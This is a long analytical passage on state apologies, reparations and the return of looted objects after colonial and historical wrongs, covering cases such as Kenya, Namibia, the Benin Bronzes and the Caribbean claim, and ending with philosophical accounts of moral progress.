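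Canada settled with former residential school pupils before it apologised to them. Thousands had sued, and in 2006 the government, the churches and the claimants agreed a settlement that provided C$10,000 for a pupil's first year at a school, C$3,000 for each later year, and further payments for serious abuse. By the time Prime Minister Stephen Harper apologised in June 2008, most of the legal risk had gone. The settlement and the apology both excluded pupils from Newfoundland and Labrador, because Canada had not set up their schools. They sued separately, won a settlement in 2016 and received their own apology from Prime Minister Justin Trudeau in November 2017.

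Under a 2006 British Columbia law, courts may not treat an apology as an admission of fault, though victims can still sue and prove their case with other evidence. Such a law removes fear of liability as a respectable excuse for refusing to apologise.

Courts have sometimes forced states to apologise. Six years after Ben Bot's careful statement about Indonesia, a court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable for executing men in the village of Rawagede in 1947. The government apologised within three months and paid €20,000 to each of the widows who had sued.

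### Empty ritual or recognition

In *Abortive Rituals* (2000), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot made an influential case against historical apologies. An apology between two people works because the wrongdoer speaks to the person who was wronged, and the exchange changes their relationship. Historical apologies apply this form to nations and peoples, as if each were one person who had lived through the centuries. But in 2022, people who had never owned slaves apologized on behalf of the Netherlands to people who had never been enslaved. In Trouillot's view, such a ritual cannot bring about the change it promises.

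His objection applies to the Dutch and Hawaiian apologies but much less to the Danish and Canadian ones, where victims heard the apology and the state that had harmed them still existed. Even for slavery, states accept that they persist through time when money is involved. Britain was still repaying the money it borrowed to compensate slave owners until 2015, although it has expressed regret for slavery without formally apologising. A government that can inherit a debt can presumably also inherit responsibility for a crime.

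Other critics think apologies mainly serve the people who make them. Tilburg University describes them as a way for states to profess liberal values, and *Sorrow of empire* treats imperial apologies as rituals of legitimation. The wording of apologies often supports this view. In his letter to former internees, President George H. W. Bush wrote that Americans had "renewed their traditional commitment to the ideals of freedom, equality, and justice". Trudeau had officially apologised for past wrongs at least ten times by 2021, according to Friedrich (2022). He used his 2016 apology to Sikh, Muslim and Hindu migrants to praise Canada's diversity.

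Even a self-congratulatory apology is a sign that attitudes have changed, because leaders can flatter their country by apologising only if their audience already believes that the acts were wrong. A colonial government in 1900 would have gained no credit from apologising for its conquests. But these apologies show little about what these states would be willing to give up.

Sagherian-Dickey, Schaafsma and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningless gestures or pathway to healing and reconciliation?*, asked the recipients. They surveyed 1,011 people in 2019 about three apologies for massacres by a state's own armed forces:

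- El Salvador's 2012 apology for the army's murder of more than 1,000 people around El Mozote in 1981;
- South Korea's 2003 apology for killing 25,000 to 30,000 civilians on Jeju Island between 1947 and 1954;
- Britain's 2010 apology for Bloody Sunday, when soldiers fatally shot 14 civilians in Derry, Northern Ireland, in 1972.

Respondents read an extract and rated the apology from 1 to 5 on its importance, its sincerity and its help with justice and reconciliation.

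| Respondents | Importance | Sincerity | Help with justice and reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Mozote area | 3.98 | 3.64 | 3.14 |
| Rest of El Salvador | 3.25 | 2.39 | 2.34 |
| Jeju Island | 3.65 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
| Rest of South Korea | 3.50 | 3.17 | 3.03 |
| Derry | 3.88 | 2.36 | 2.33 |
| England | 3.22 | 2.65 | 2.21 |

The harmed communities all rated the apology as fairly important, which counts against the claim that such apologies mean nothing to the people who receive them. They were less sure that it helped. People in Derry thought the British apology was important but not very sincere, and their average trust in British institutions was only 1.52 out of 5. When Sagherian-Dickey and colleagues adjusted for trust, the difference in perceived sincerity between Derry and England disappeared.

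These results may not carry over to slavery, since the massacres were recent enough for many respondents to remember them or to have lost relatives in them. The researchers also recruited participants through local contacts rather than by random sampling.

Zoodsma told Univers that victims usually see an apology as the start of a process that should lead to reparations or prosecutions, while the rest of society tends to regard the matter as closed. Victims then experience the apology as a broken promise. The International Center for Transitional Justice, which advises countries on dealing with past abuses, takes a compatible view in *What Makes a Public Apology Meaningful?*, judging that the best apologies accept responsibility clearly and come with material help. Apologies can also be reversed, and Zoodsma noted that the PVV, a far-right Dutch party, wanted to retract the apology for slavery.

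### Pressure, cost and what remained

Victims and their descendants did most of the campaigning for these apologies. Japanese Americans sought redress through the 1970s and 1980s, with help from members of Congress who had been interned as children. In Canada, the Indigenous leader Phil Fontaine spoke publicly in 1990 about the abuse he had suffered at school. Naja Lyberth, a Greenlandic psychologist, described in 2017 how a doctor had fitted her with a contraceptive coil when she was about fourteen, and other women then came forward.

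Legal pressure explains much of the timing in Canada. It also mattered in Denmark, where 143 Greenlandic women sued the state in March 2024 for 300,000 kroner each, the sum the government later agreed to pay every woman who qualified. Meanwhile, President Donald Trump's renewed demand that Greenland become American had made the island far more important to Denmark. On 27 August 2025, the day Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen apologised in writing, Denmark also summoned the senior American diplomat in Copenhagen over reports of covert influence operations in Greenland. Denmark had agreed to an inquiry into the coils before Trump returned to office, so his demand cannot be the whole reason for the apology, though it probably made delay riskier.

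Australia's apology came after a change of government. John Howard, prime minister from 1996 to 2007, expressed regret but refused to apologise, arguing that present generations should not accept blame for the actions of earlier ones. Kevin Rudd defeated him and apologised on 13 February 2008, the second day of the new parliament, but ruled out federal compensation.

The internment payments are the best evidence of moral conviction among these cases. Japanese Americans were about 0.3 per cent of the population, and their lawsuit for compensation was failing in the courts. Congress paid anyway, at some political risk, since 156 members of the House voted against the measure. It helped the measure's supporters that the internees were easier to accept as members of the community than a colonized people overseas, because most were American citizens and their sons had fought in the wartime army.

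Most governments paid little. The US internment payments totalled $1.6 billion, about 0.15 per cent of federal spending in 1988. The Dutch fund for raising awareness of slavery equals about 0.05 per cent of one year's central government spending. At abolition the Dutch state had paid Surinamese slave owners 300 guilders for each person freed and had paid the freed people nothing. Canada paid much more, about C$4.8 billion to former pupils, but under a settlement that lawsuits had forced.

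State apologies came too late to repair anything for victims who had already died. About a third of the interned Japanese Americans had probably died before Congress apologised, and at least 4,000 children had died at Canada's residential schools. Bruce Trevorrow, the first member of Australia's Stolen Generations to win compensation in court, was awarded A$525,000 in 2007 and died four months after Rudd's apology.

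A government can still keep a promise not to repeat the wrong. Australia's record since Rudd's 2008 apology is poor. About 9,000 Indigenous children were living in state-arranged care that year, and the number has since roughly doubled. Child protection differs from a policy of assimilation, and many of these children live with relatives, but the separations Rudd apologised for have not stopped.

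When Harper apologised in Canada, his government was already facing a complaint that it underfunded child welfare for First Nations families on reserves, which left more children in foster care. The government fought the case for years, but in 2016 a human rights tribunal ruled that the underfunding was racial discrimination. In 2023 a court approved a C$23 billion settlement, nearly five times what Canada had paid former pupils of the residential schools.

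## Reparations and the return of objects

A government can apologise without returning what it took. Restitution means giving back what was taken, such as land, remains or objects. Reparations are payments or other measures meant to repair a wrong, even when what the victims lost cannot be returned. Yamamoto and Serrano, in *Reparations Theory and Practice Then and Now*, date the modern run of reparations claims from the American payments to interned Japanese Americans in the late 1980s. Most of those internees were citizens of the country that paid them. People in former colonies have a harder task because they cannot vote in the states they make claims against.

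### Kenya's torture survivors

In 2009 five elderly Kenyans sued the British government in London over torture in the detention camps of the 1950s. Paulo Nzili said his captors had castrated him, and Jane Mara said guards had sexually assaulted her with a heated bottle. Wambugu Nyingi had survived the beatings at Hola. By 2012 the government accepted that colonial officials had tortured the claimants, but it still denied that it owed them anything.

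The British government's lawyers first argued that Kenya had inherited any liability at independence. In July 2011 Justice Richard McCombe ruled that the claimants had an arguable case against Britain itself. The government then argued that they had sued too late, since English law normally allows three years for personal injury claims. In October 2012 McCombe waived the limit for the three claimants still in the case. He thought a fair trial was possible because the colonial administration had kept thorough records.

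Some of those records had been hidden from historians for decades. Historians advising the claimants insisted that papers were missing, and in 2011 the Foreign Office admitted that it held about 8,800 files from 37 former colonies at Hanslope Park, a secure government site. *European governments and African demands for reparations*, a 2012 commentary, credits legal and historical expertise of this kind with making European politicians take the Kenyan and Namibian claims seriously. Inflated rhetoric at a United Nations conference on racism in Durban in 2001 had let them dismiss the subject.

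On 6 June 2013 the foreign secretary, William Hague, expressed regret for the torture. According to *Time for Reparations*, Britain agreed to pay £19.9 million for 5,228 claimants as a "full and final settlement". That is about £3,800 each before legal costs, which came out of the same sum. Hague told Parliament that Britain still denied liability for the colonial administration's actions and that the settlement set no precedent.

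Legal pressure explains the payment better than remorse does, since the government resisted for four years and settled only after losing twice in court, with a public trial ahead. The sum was trivial for Britain, so ministers were probably more worried about other claims. In 2018 the High Court dismissed a case by some 40,000 more Kenyans, mainly because too much time had passed. By its own count, Britain had detained about 80,000 people without trial in Kenya. It paid only about one claimant for every fifteen people detained, and many former detainees had died before 2013.

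### Germany's offer to Namibia

In January 1904 the Herero of what is now Namibia rebelled against German settlers who were taking their land and cattle. General Lothar von Trotha drove them into the desert, and that October he ordered his troops to shoot every Herero man they found in the colony and to turn back the women and children. The Nama rebelled later that year. Thousands from both peoples died in camps. Historians commonly estimate that about 65,000 of 80,000 Herero and 10,000 of 20,000 Nama had died by 1908.

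Krautwald (2023), in *Namibia's long history of anti-colonial justice*, describes a long campaign for reparations by Namibians themselves, though many people see such African claims as recent. The Namibian and German governments began formal talks in 2015. On 28 May 2021 Heiko Maas, the German foreign minister, announced a joint declaration in which Germany acknowledged that its colonial-era killings in Namibia were, "from today's perspective", genocide. Germany offered €1.1 billion over thirty years, of which €1.05 billion was for development projects in the regions where most descendants live and €50 million was for research and remembrance.

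The qualification "from today's perspective" had a legal purpose. States adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, so Germany could use the word "genocide" while maintaining that it had broken no law against genocide in 1904. It also avoided calling the money reparations, describing the payments as a moral and political commitment that gave nobody a right to sue.

Many Herero and Nama leaders rejected the declaration. They objected that the two governments had negotiated without the representatives the communities had chosen, that the money would go through state programmes, and that Germany refused to call it reparations. The offer also left out descendants whose families had fled to Botswana and South Africa. In January 2023 Bernadus Swartbooi, an opposition politician, and several traditional authorities asked Namibia's High Court to strike down the declaration. The governments resumed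 talks on additions to the text. By 28 May 2025, when Namibia held its first national day of remembrance for the genocide, the governments had not signed the declaration and Germany had paid none of the money.

Germany's offer to Namibia comes to about €37 million a year, less than 0.01 per cent of what the German federal government spent in 2021. It was close to the ordinary development aid that Germany had given Namibia since independence in 1990. If Germany had cut that aid to make room for the new programme, the declaration would have added almost nothing to its spending.

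### Objects in European museums

In February 1897 a British force captured Benin City, in what is now Nigeria, after local soldiers had killed most of an earlier British party. The force exiled the Oba, or king, and carried off thousands of brass plaques, ivories and other royal objects, now known as the Benin Bronzes. The Admiralty sold many of them to cover its costs, and German museums were among the main buyers. A database called Digital Benin lists more than 5,000 objects in some 130 institutions.

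Germany returned the most Benin Bronzes. Critics had attacked the plan to show some of them in the Humboldt Forum, a new museum in Berlin. In July 2022 Germany and Nigeria signed an agreement that allowed German museums to transfer ownership of about 1,100 objects. That December the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, took about twenty of them to Nigeria. About a third of Berlin's roughly 500 objects stayed in the city on a ten-year loan.

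In 2023 the Nigerian president declared that the returned Benin bronzes belonged to the Oba, a descendant of the king whom Britain had exiled. Some Germans complained that a public collection had become private property. But restitution gives owners back the right to decide what happens to their objects, and anyone who returns an object with conditions on its display keeps part of that right. Nigerians also disagree about who should control the bronzes. In November 2025 protesters who supported the Oba's claim disrupted the opening of a museum in Benin City whose founders had once hoped to display them.

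French law forbids museums to give away state collections, so parliament has had to pass a law for each return. President Macron promised in 2017 to make returns to Africa possible within five years. The next year Felwine Sarr and Bénédicte Savoy, two scholars he had asked for advice, counted about 90,000 objects from sub-Saharan Africa in French public collections. In 2020 parliament approved the return of 26 royal treasures to the Republic of Benin and a sword to Senegal. In July 2025 it added a talking drum that French officials had seized in Ivory Coast in 1916. These 28 objects are about 0.03 per cent of the 90,000. That month the government also proposed a general procedure for returning objects that France had acquired improperly between 1815 and 1972.

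The Dutch rule is more generous. Since 2021 the government has aimed to return, without conditions, any state-owned object that a former Dutch colony lost against its will, if the country asks for it. It returned 478 objects to Indonesia and Sri Lanka in 2023. In June 2025 it handed Nigeria 119 Benin Bronzes, although Nigeria was never a Dutch colony. Three months later it agreed to give Indonesia more than 28,000 fossils that the Dutch scientist Eugène Dubois collected there, including the remains known as Java Man.

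Britain has kept most of what its soldiers took. The British Museum has more than 900 objects from Benin, and a 1963 act prevents it from giving them away except in narrow circumstances. Smaller institutions have more freedom, and in 2022 the Horniman Museum in London transferred ownership of 72 objects to Nigeria. Two years later the British Museum and the Victoria and Albert Museum lent Ghana 32 gold and silver pieces from the Asante royal court, many of them looted in nineteenth-century wars. The loan let people see the objects in Ghana but left ownership in Britain.

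These returns are some of the better evidence of moral conviction, because no court forced Germany or the Netherlands to act and Nigeria could do little to punish them for refusing. But the two countries gave up little. Museums display only a small part of what they own, few voters will mind losing a plaque from a storeroom, and both countries gained goodwill in Africa or Asia.

### The Caribbean claim

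Claims over slavery are larger than any of these. The Caribbean Community, or Caricom, a bloc made up mostly of former British colonies, set up a reparations commission in 2013 and published a ten-point plan the next year. It asks European states for:

1. a full formal apology;
2. help for descendants of the enslaved who want to resettle in Africa;
3. a development programme for indigenous peoples;
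4. museums and other cultural institutions;
5. help with public health, including high rates of diabetes and high blood pressure;
6. an end to illiteracy;
7. programmes to rebuild knowledge of Africa and ties with it;
8. psychological rehabilitation;
9. transfers of technology;
10. cancellation of debt.

Caricom did not ask for payments to individuals, and its plan gives no total. AsiaOne's *King Charles' sorrow over slavery faces test as reparations movement gains ground* (2026) quotes the historian Alan Lester, who thinks opponents have "successfully weaponised" the idea that reparations mean writing a cheque.

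The best-known published total comes from the Brattle Group, an American consultancy. In *Quantification of Reparations for Transatlantic Chattel Slavery* (2023), Bazelon and colleagues estimated how many people were enslaved in each territory, including those born there, and how many years of life and freedom they lost, for a total of about 19 million people and 800 million years. They valued the unpaid work and early deaths, added sums for lost liberty, injury, mental anguish and sexual violence, and then added interest to the present. They used today's wealth gaps to estimate harm since emancipation, which added about $23 trillion. The total was $100 trillion to $131 trillion. Britain's share was $24 trillion (about £18.8 trillion), or about seven times its yearly national income.

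Dhondy, in *As Charles Says 'So Sorry', Lenny Says 'Show Me The £18 Trillion'*, mocks the comedian Lenny Henry and the writer Marcus Ryder for claiming in a book that Britain owes £18 trillion, and calls their method a mystery. Their figure is close to Brattle's. The method is public, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions, and the interest rate alone can change it enormously. The £20 million that Parliament gave slave owners would have grown to about £5.8 billion by 2026 at 3 per cent a year, and to about £234 billion at 5 per cent. A figure like Brattle's is therefore better evidence that the harm was vast than of how much any particular state should pay.

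### The General Assembly vote of March 2026

On 25 March 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution that declared the trafficking and enslavement of Africans the gravest crime against humanity and called claims for reparations a concrete step towards remedy. Africanews' *Slave trade* (2026) credits Ghana's president, John Mahama, with pushing for the resolution. It passed by 123 votes to 3, with 52 abstentions. UN News' *UN resolution urges reparations for slavery's 'historical wrongs'* lists Argentina, Israel and the United States as the opponents. Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and all 27 members of the European Union abstained, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution condemning the transatlantic slave trade*.

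The American representative, Dan Negrea, said the United States recognised no legal right to reparations for wrongs that international law did not forbid when they happened. He also objected to ranking crimes against humanity. Britain abstained partly for the same legal reason. Its representative, James Kariuki, said states must judge an event by the law of its time (CityNews, *Jamaica takes its case for reparations for Britain's role in slavery*, 2026). *UN classes slave trade as 'gravest crime against humanity'* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that the EU's representative raised similar doubts about applying law retroactively.

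The rule protects people from punishment under laws that didn't exist when they acted. But several states that relied on it in this vote had laws that once permitted the trade. Ogwezzy (2025) sets out the opposing view that slavery and colonialism broke customary international law, the rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. Even if the United States is right that it has no duty to pay, the rule doesn't stop it from paying. It compensated Japanese Americans in 1988, although its Supreme Court had upheld their exclusion from the West Coast in 1944.

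### Britain and the Antigua summit

British policy on slavery changed in two years, mostly in what the government was willing to discuss. In October 2024 the Commonwealth, an association of 56 states that are mostly former British colonies, met in Samoa. Britain had wanted to keep reparations off the agenda, according to Ghana News Agency's *Time has come for reparations dialogue, Commonwealth heads agree*. Leaders nevertheless noted calls for talks on "reparatory justice". Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said Britain would not pay.

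Caribbean governments kept up the pressure in 2026. On 7 September Jamaica petitioned King Charles III, who is still its head of state, to put three questions to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the highest court for several former colonies. Black Enterprise's *Jamaica's Slavery Reparations Petition Moves To Privy Council* (2026) sets them out:

- whether it was lawful to transport Africans to Jamaica and enslave them there under British rule;
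- whether doing so broke the international law of the time;
- whether Britain has a legal duty to provide a remedy.

Jamaica relied on an act of 1833, the year Parliament voted to abolish slavery. Its culture minister, Olivia Grange, announced on 22 September that the king had referred the petition to the committee. An opinion in Jamaica's favour would not compel Britain to pay, but it would undermine the legal argument Britain had made at the UN in March. In August a UN committee said that countries had a legal duty to consider reparations, according to *Jamaican minister 'encouraged' by Buckingham Palace's engagement with slavery reparations petition* in The Straits Times. By contrast, the right-wing British party Reform UK had proposed in April refusing visas to people from countries that seek reparations.

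On 30 October, days before a Commonwealth summit, Andy Burnham wrote in the *Guardian* that Britons had led the way in abolishing slavery but had also taken part in the trade. He was open to a formal apology, which Britain had never made. He rejected reparations, saying that people today could not be liable for wrongs they had played no personal part in, committed "in a different age under different laws". ABC News' *The UK's stance on its role in the slave trade is shifting* (2026) reports that he offered instead to work with other rich countries and investors so that poorer Commonwealth states could repay their debts more slowly and at lower interest.

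Caricom welcomed the prospect of an apology but rejected the refusal to pay. Richardson (2026), in *Caricom*, reports that the organisation's chair, Philip J. Pierre of Saint Lucia, was ready to negotiate but wanted reparatory justice at the centre of the talks. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, objected to an apology, arguing that it would be used to demand cash.

The Commonwealth summit met in Antigua and Barbuda from 1 to 4 November. The king spoke of his "profound personal sorrow" but did not apologise. In their final statement, leaders welcomed Britain's agreement to a "structured, time-bound, inclusive and good-faith dialogue" on the slave trade and its harms. They put this under the heading "Reparatory Justice" and also mentioned African and Caribbean efforts to recover cultural heritage (Hindustan Times, *UK agrees to 'good-faith' talks on slavery at Commonwealth summit*). Lloyd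 and Lynch (2026) report in *UK agrees to 'time-bound' talks on 'historical harms' of slave trade* that leaders also said the time had come for a "meaningful, truthful and respectful conversation". Leaders had used the same words in Samoa two years earlier.

The dialogue was "time-bound", but the leaders set no dates. The host, Prime Minister Gaston Browne, told reporters that he expected the talks within twelve months and that the framework should be ready by the end of 2026 or early 2027 (Africanews). Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, also gave a timeframe of a year and hinted at an apology when Britain hosts the G20 summit in 2027. Britain promised £40 million over three years for Caribbean infrastructure.

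By 9 November Mahama had announced three panels to work out practical forms of reparatory justice. He said reparations could include debt relief and investment in health, education and growth. Burnham has also offered help with debt, so the two sides are closer than their public statements suggest. They still disagree about whether Britain owes this help, which matters because a government can cut aid when its budget is tight but still owes a debt until it has paid.

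Burnham gave a strategic reason for the change as well as a moral one, promising "difficult conversations to safeguard the Commonwealth for the future" (Deccan Chronicle, *UK PM Open to Slavery Apology, Rules Out Reparations*, 2026). *It's not them, it's you* (Irish Times, 2026) connects the quarrel with Britain's weaker position after leaving the European Union. Trade with the Commonwealth has not grown as a share of British trade, and in 2024 the leaders of India and South Africa skipped the Samoa summit to attend a meeting with China and Brazil. Small Caribbean states cannot force Britain to pay, but together they can make the Commonwealth less useful to it.

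### Waldron on injustices that time overtakes

A state can inherit obligations that none of its present citizens incurred, so Burnham's point about personal innocence is not the strongest objection to reparations. The New Zealand legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offered a better one in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992). He accepted that European settlers had stolen indigenous land, but asked whether holding it must still be unjust generations later.

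Waldron imagines several groups on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. One group starts using another's hole without permission, which is wrong because it has enough water of its own. Then a drought dries up every hole except the one the intruders are using. Its owners would now have to share it with everyone, so the intruders have a right to drink there. Their use of the hole has become just, although they did nothing to deserve it, and Waldron calls this supersession.

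Waldron also doubted that anyone could calculate what full repair would require. To put the descendants where they would have been without the wrong, we would have to know what their ancestors would have done with their property. They might have kept it, sold it or lost it, and a guess about what a sensible person would have chosen is not the same as an actual choice. He did not object to symbolic payments, and thought the money for Japanese American internees was a way for a country to show that it would not forget what it had done.

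The argument is most convincing for land where many people now live. Evicting families from their homes in a modern city would create new victims, most of whom took nothing from anyone. The argument is much weaker for empty public land, such as the federal part of the Black Hills, where returning ownership would make nobody homeless. Changed circumstances can excuse an old theft only if the present distribution is fair. That is hard to claim in Namibia, where white farmers still owned about 70 per cent of the commercial farmland in 2018 and many descendants of the dispossessed have no land.

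A person who needs a waterhole may have no other, but a state can pay reparations from general taxes without depriving anyone of something they depend on. Waldron's doubts about guesswork count against estimates like Brattle's, but less against claims over Haiti's payments to France, which are on record. His argument applies least to museum objects, since nobody in London or Berlin depends on a brass plaque to live.

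The main reply is *Historical Rights and Fair Shares* (1995), in which the philosopher A. John Simmons argues that changed circumstances can shrink a right without ending it. In Waldron's story, the owners must share the water, but they keep a claim to a fair share of their own waterhole, and the intruders still owe them something for the years before the drought. A people who lost a whole territory may no longer be entitled to all of it, but they can still claim a reasonable part of that land and need not accept something else of equal value. Simmons's view explains why it was not unreasonable for the Sioux to refuse $105 million and go on asking for the Black Hills.

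Another difficulty is that nobody caused the drought, whereas settlers caused most of the changes that now make land hard to return, by taking it, selling it and building on it. If those changes cancel the claim, a state can get rid of what it owes by delaying. Waldron could answer that children born in a settler city did not choose this and still need somewhere to live. That is a good reason not to evict them, but their government can still pay compensation.

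### Pressure and price

Survivors, descendants and the governments of former colonies pressed for nearly all these measures, but their leverage varied. The Kenyans could turn to English courts, Caribbean states have votes at the UN and in the Commonwealth, and Nigeria could rely on little beyond German museums' embarrassment. Shifts in power help explain why Britain agreed to talk, but they don't explain the Dutch and German returns well.

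None of the money would have been noticeable in the giver's budget.

| Measure | Amount | Approximate yearly cost as a share of government spending |
|---|---|---|
| Britain to Kenyan torture survivors, 2013 | £19.9 million, once | 0.003 per cent |
| Germany's offer to Namibia, 2021 | €1.1 billion over thirty years | 0.007 per cent of federal spending |
| Britain's infrastructure money for the Caribbean, 2026 | £40 million over three years | 0.001 per cent |

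The Kenyan payment was the only compensation actually paid, and the government made it to end a lawsuit. Britain does not count the Caribbean money as reparations. In the 1830s Parliament spent a far larger share of its budget compensating slave owners, who could influence its decisions.

Returning objects costs museums little, but it can still be a real concession. The Netherlands gave up ownership of its bronzes and fossils, while Britain committed itself to almost nothing by lending objects to Ghana. A British apology in 2027 would also cost little if ministers first secured agreement that it created no liability. Cancelling debt would cost far more, which may be why Burnham has so far offered only longer repayment and lower interest.

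The Kenyan settlement compensated people who had themselves been tortured, though more than fifty years late. No survivor of the Herero and Nama genocide was alive to hear Germany's declaration, and nobody who lived through Atlantic slavery can now receive reparations. Metal objects such as the Benin bronzes can still be returned after the people they were taken from have died. Most of the surviving plaques could go back to Benin City, where artists still cast brass for the Oba's court, but the sale in 1897 scattered them and left no record of how many had hung in the palace.

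Some of the harm continues and could be reduced. Several Caribbean governments spend heavily on debt payments, which limits what they can spend on schools and hospitals. Lower interest would help people alive now, though how much depends on the terms. Private lenders hold part of the debt, and Britain cannot order them to accept less.

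## Moral progress or shifts in power: the competing explanations

Britain gave up a profitable slave trade to help people who could not threaten it, and some 160 years later it expelled the Chagos islanders to make room for a military base. A general explanation of how strong states treat weak peoples has to account for both. Shifts in power easily explain the expulsion, but it is harder to explain the end of the slave trade that way. The main competing explanations are moral learning and the safety and wealth of the people in charge.

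### The case for moral learning

The American philosopher Michael Huemer defends a strong version of the moral learning explanation. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that societies are converging on liberal values because those values are true. By liberal values he means that people are moral equals, that individuals deserve respect, and that gratuitous coercion and violence are wrong. As evidence, he cites the fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. He also notes that every country has outlawed slavery, and that no country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were by the time he wrote.

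Huemer reaches his conclusion by eliminating alternatives. Biological evolution is too slow to explain the changes. Americans ended legal segregation in the 1960s, and nobody thinks this happened because racists had stopped having children. Cultural drift would move opinion in different directions on different issues, but opinion on slavery, war, torture and votes for women moved in the same direction for centuries in nearly every society. If local causes such as Lincoln's need to win a war explained abolition, it would be a coincidence that every other country abolished slavery too.

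Huemer compares ethics with science. Early societies told incompatible stories about the origin of the Earth, but astronomers from Japan to Venezuela now agree that it is 4.5 billion years old. People converge like this when there is something to discover and they have a means of discovering it. Huemer thinks reason gives people such a means in ethics, as it does in mathematics.

The process he describes is slow and needs no moral geniuses. In any society, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and can see a little beyond its norms. John Locke, for example, argued in 1689 for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so society improves a little, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. British abolitionists moved in steps of this kind, attacking the slave trade, then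 the treatment of the enslaved, then slavery, and finally apprenticeship.

Moral facts cannot push objects or people around, so Huemer has to explain how the injustice of slavery could help to explain its end. He offers an inference:

1. Human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come, in time, to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
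4. People tend to abolish practices that they generally regard as seriously unjust.
5. So people would probably, in time, abolish slavery.

The weakest premise of the moral-progress explanation is that people abolish what they think unjust. Most Britons disapproved of slavery for decades before any significant group demanded action. British ministers accepted the principle of self-determination but still removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands.

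Huemer's reformers are also mostly writers, professors and politicians, whereas Samuel Sharpe was an enslaved deacon, and the people who walked off the coffee estates of São Paulo in 1887 could influence events only by leaving. Huemer attributes the end of the British Empire to the fact that "the British had a conscience" rather than to a lack of power, but in India, at least, Britain was also losing the means to stay.

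The psychologist Steven Pinker's account of moral learning puts less weight on moral truth. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) he argues that cheaper printing and rising literacy let far more people read novels, memoirs and travel books, and that readers of these books practise seeing the world from someone else's position. He cites experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson, in which people who imagined the feelings of one member of a despised group became more sympathetic to the whole group. Pinker argues that reasoning then widens sympathy further, much as Singer proposed, because people who must justify themselves to others find it hard to defend giving their own interests special weight.

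The timing fits Pinker's explanation, since reading grew before the reforms of the late eighteenth century. In 1789 Olaudah Equiano, a formerly enslaved man living in England, published his life story, which went through nine editions in five years. Brown, the historian of British abolition, told Asterisk that the campaign focused on making people see what everybody knew but did not want to think about.

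The Netherlands doesn't fit Pinker's explanation well. It was among the most literate and commercial societies in Europe, but it produced no mass abolition movement like Britain's and kept slavery until 1863. Brown counts it among the countries that gave up the slave trade under British pressure. Reading may help people imagine the suffering of others without leading them to act on it.

### Safety and abundance

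In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Buchanan and Powell think that people can be generous or hostile to outsiders, depending on their circumstances. They compare this to water fleas, some species of which grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so a flea in safe water does better without it.

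Buchanan and Powell suggest that hostility to outsiders develops in a similar way. People who grow up among signs of attack, disease or fierce competition for resources draw the moral circle tightly. Where those signs are missing, people can draw it more widely and gain trade, marriage partners and allies. The response varies by degree.

People become suspicious of strangers more easily than they come to trust them. For early humans, mistaking a dangerous stranger for a harmless one could be fatal, while the opposite mistake only meant losing a chance to cooperate. Buchanan and Powell think this is why people readily blame a whole group for one member's violence but rarely credit a whole group with one member's kindness.

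Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it becomes widespread and stable only when life is fairly safe and prosperous. Concern for outsiders shrinks if harsh conditions return, or if people wrongly come to believe that they are under threat, which gives ambitious leaders a reason to frighten them. Schools in Nazi Germany taught the Golden Rule, but a teachers' manual specified that it applied only to racial comrades. Germans were as literate as any people in the world, so this example also counts against Pinker's appeal to literacy. Buchanan and Powell add that propaganda calling people vermin is itself a sign of moral progress, since propagandists would not need to deny anyone's humanity if their audience did not think that humanity mattered.

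Buchanan and Powell claim to have found only necessary conditions for inclusion, not sufficient ones. Safety makes concern for outsiders possible, but people must also use their capacity to examine and change the norms they live by, which Buchanan and Powell call open-ended normativity. This helps answer one of Huemer's objections. He rejects the idea that wealth and security make people liberal, since aristocrats had both and oppressed everyone else. Aristocrats are a counterexample to the claim that security is sufficient, but not to the claim that it is necessary. They also lived off the people they dominated, so concern for those people would have threatened their own wealth.

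The philosopher Allan Gibbard, reviewing Buchanan and Powell's book, found its main thesis highly plausible but wanted to know why some moral criticisms persuade people and others do not. He thought much of the answer must lie in the force of asking how you would feel if someone did the same to you. The evolutionary story is also speculative, since nobody can observe how early human groups treated each other. Buchanan and Powell concede this and say their case needs only a flexible human capacity, whether or not evolution selected for it. They do not expect progress to continue by itself, and describe the recent trend towards inclusion as "not inevitable or perhaps even probable".

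### Doubts about the trend

In *The Narrowing Circle* (2012), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern questions whether the moral circle is expanding at all. Gwern argues that believers in the expansion count every group that enters the circle and overlook those that leave, such as gods and the dead. Ancient Greeks and Romans gave enormous weight to the wishes of their gods. Many societies fed their dead, kept up their graves and honoured conditions that the dead had placed on property. Modern courts often set such conditions aside, and Gwern concludes that the dead may be worse off now than ever before.

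Other practices have come and gone. Gwern describes parts of northern Europe that went from little judicial torture to a great deal under Rome, then to juries and fines, then back to torture as later states revived Roman law, and finally to abolition. This longer record looks more like a cycle than the progress that the last change alone would suggest.

The gods are Gwern's weakest example. An atheist ignores Apollo because he doesn't believe Apollo exists, which doesn't show that his moral circle has narrowed. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis making the same point about people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in them, and who have not become more humane. In an online discussion of the essay, started by guzey, a reader imagined islanders who stop sacrificing to a volcano god when they find his crater empty. They care about gods as much as ever and would resume the sacrifices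 if he appeared. Another reader replied that this argument also applies to expansion. Abolitionists won partly by refuting false beliefs about Africans, so some of the apparent growth in sympathy may be better information applied to old values.

Gwern's treason example is closer to the colonial cases. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, although some Americans still spy for foreign governments. Gwern thinks this is because no traitor could now endanger the country, and expects executions would return if one could. Buchanan and Powell would predict the same.

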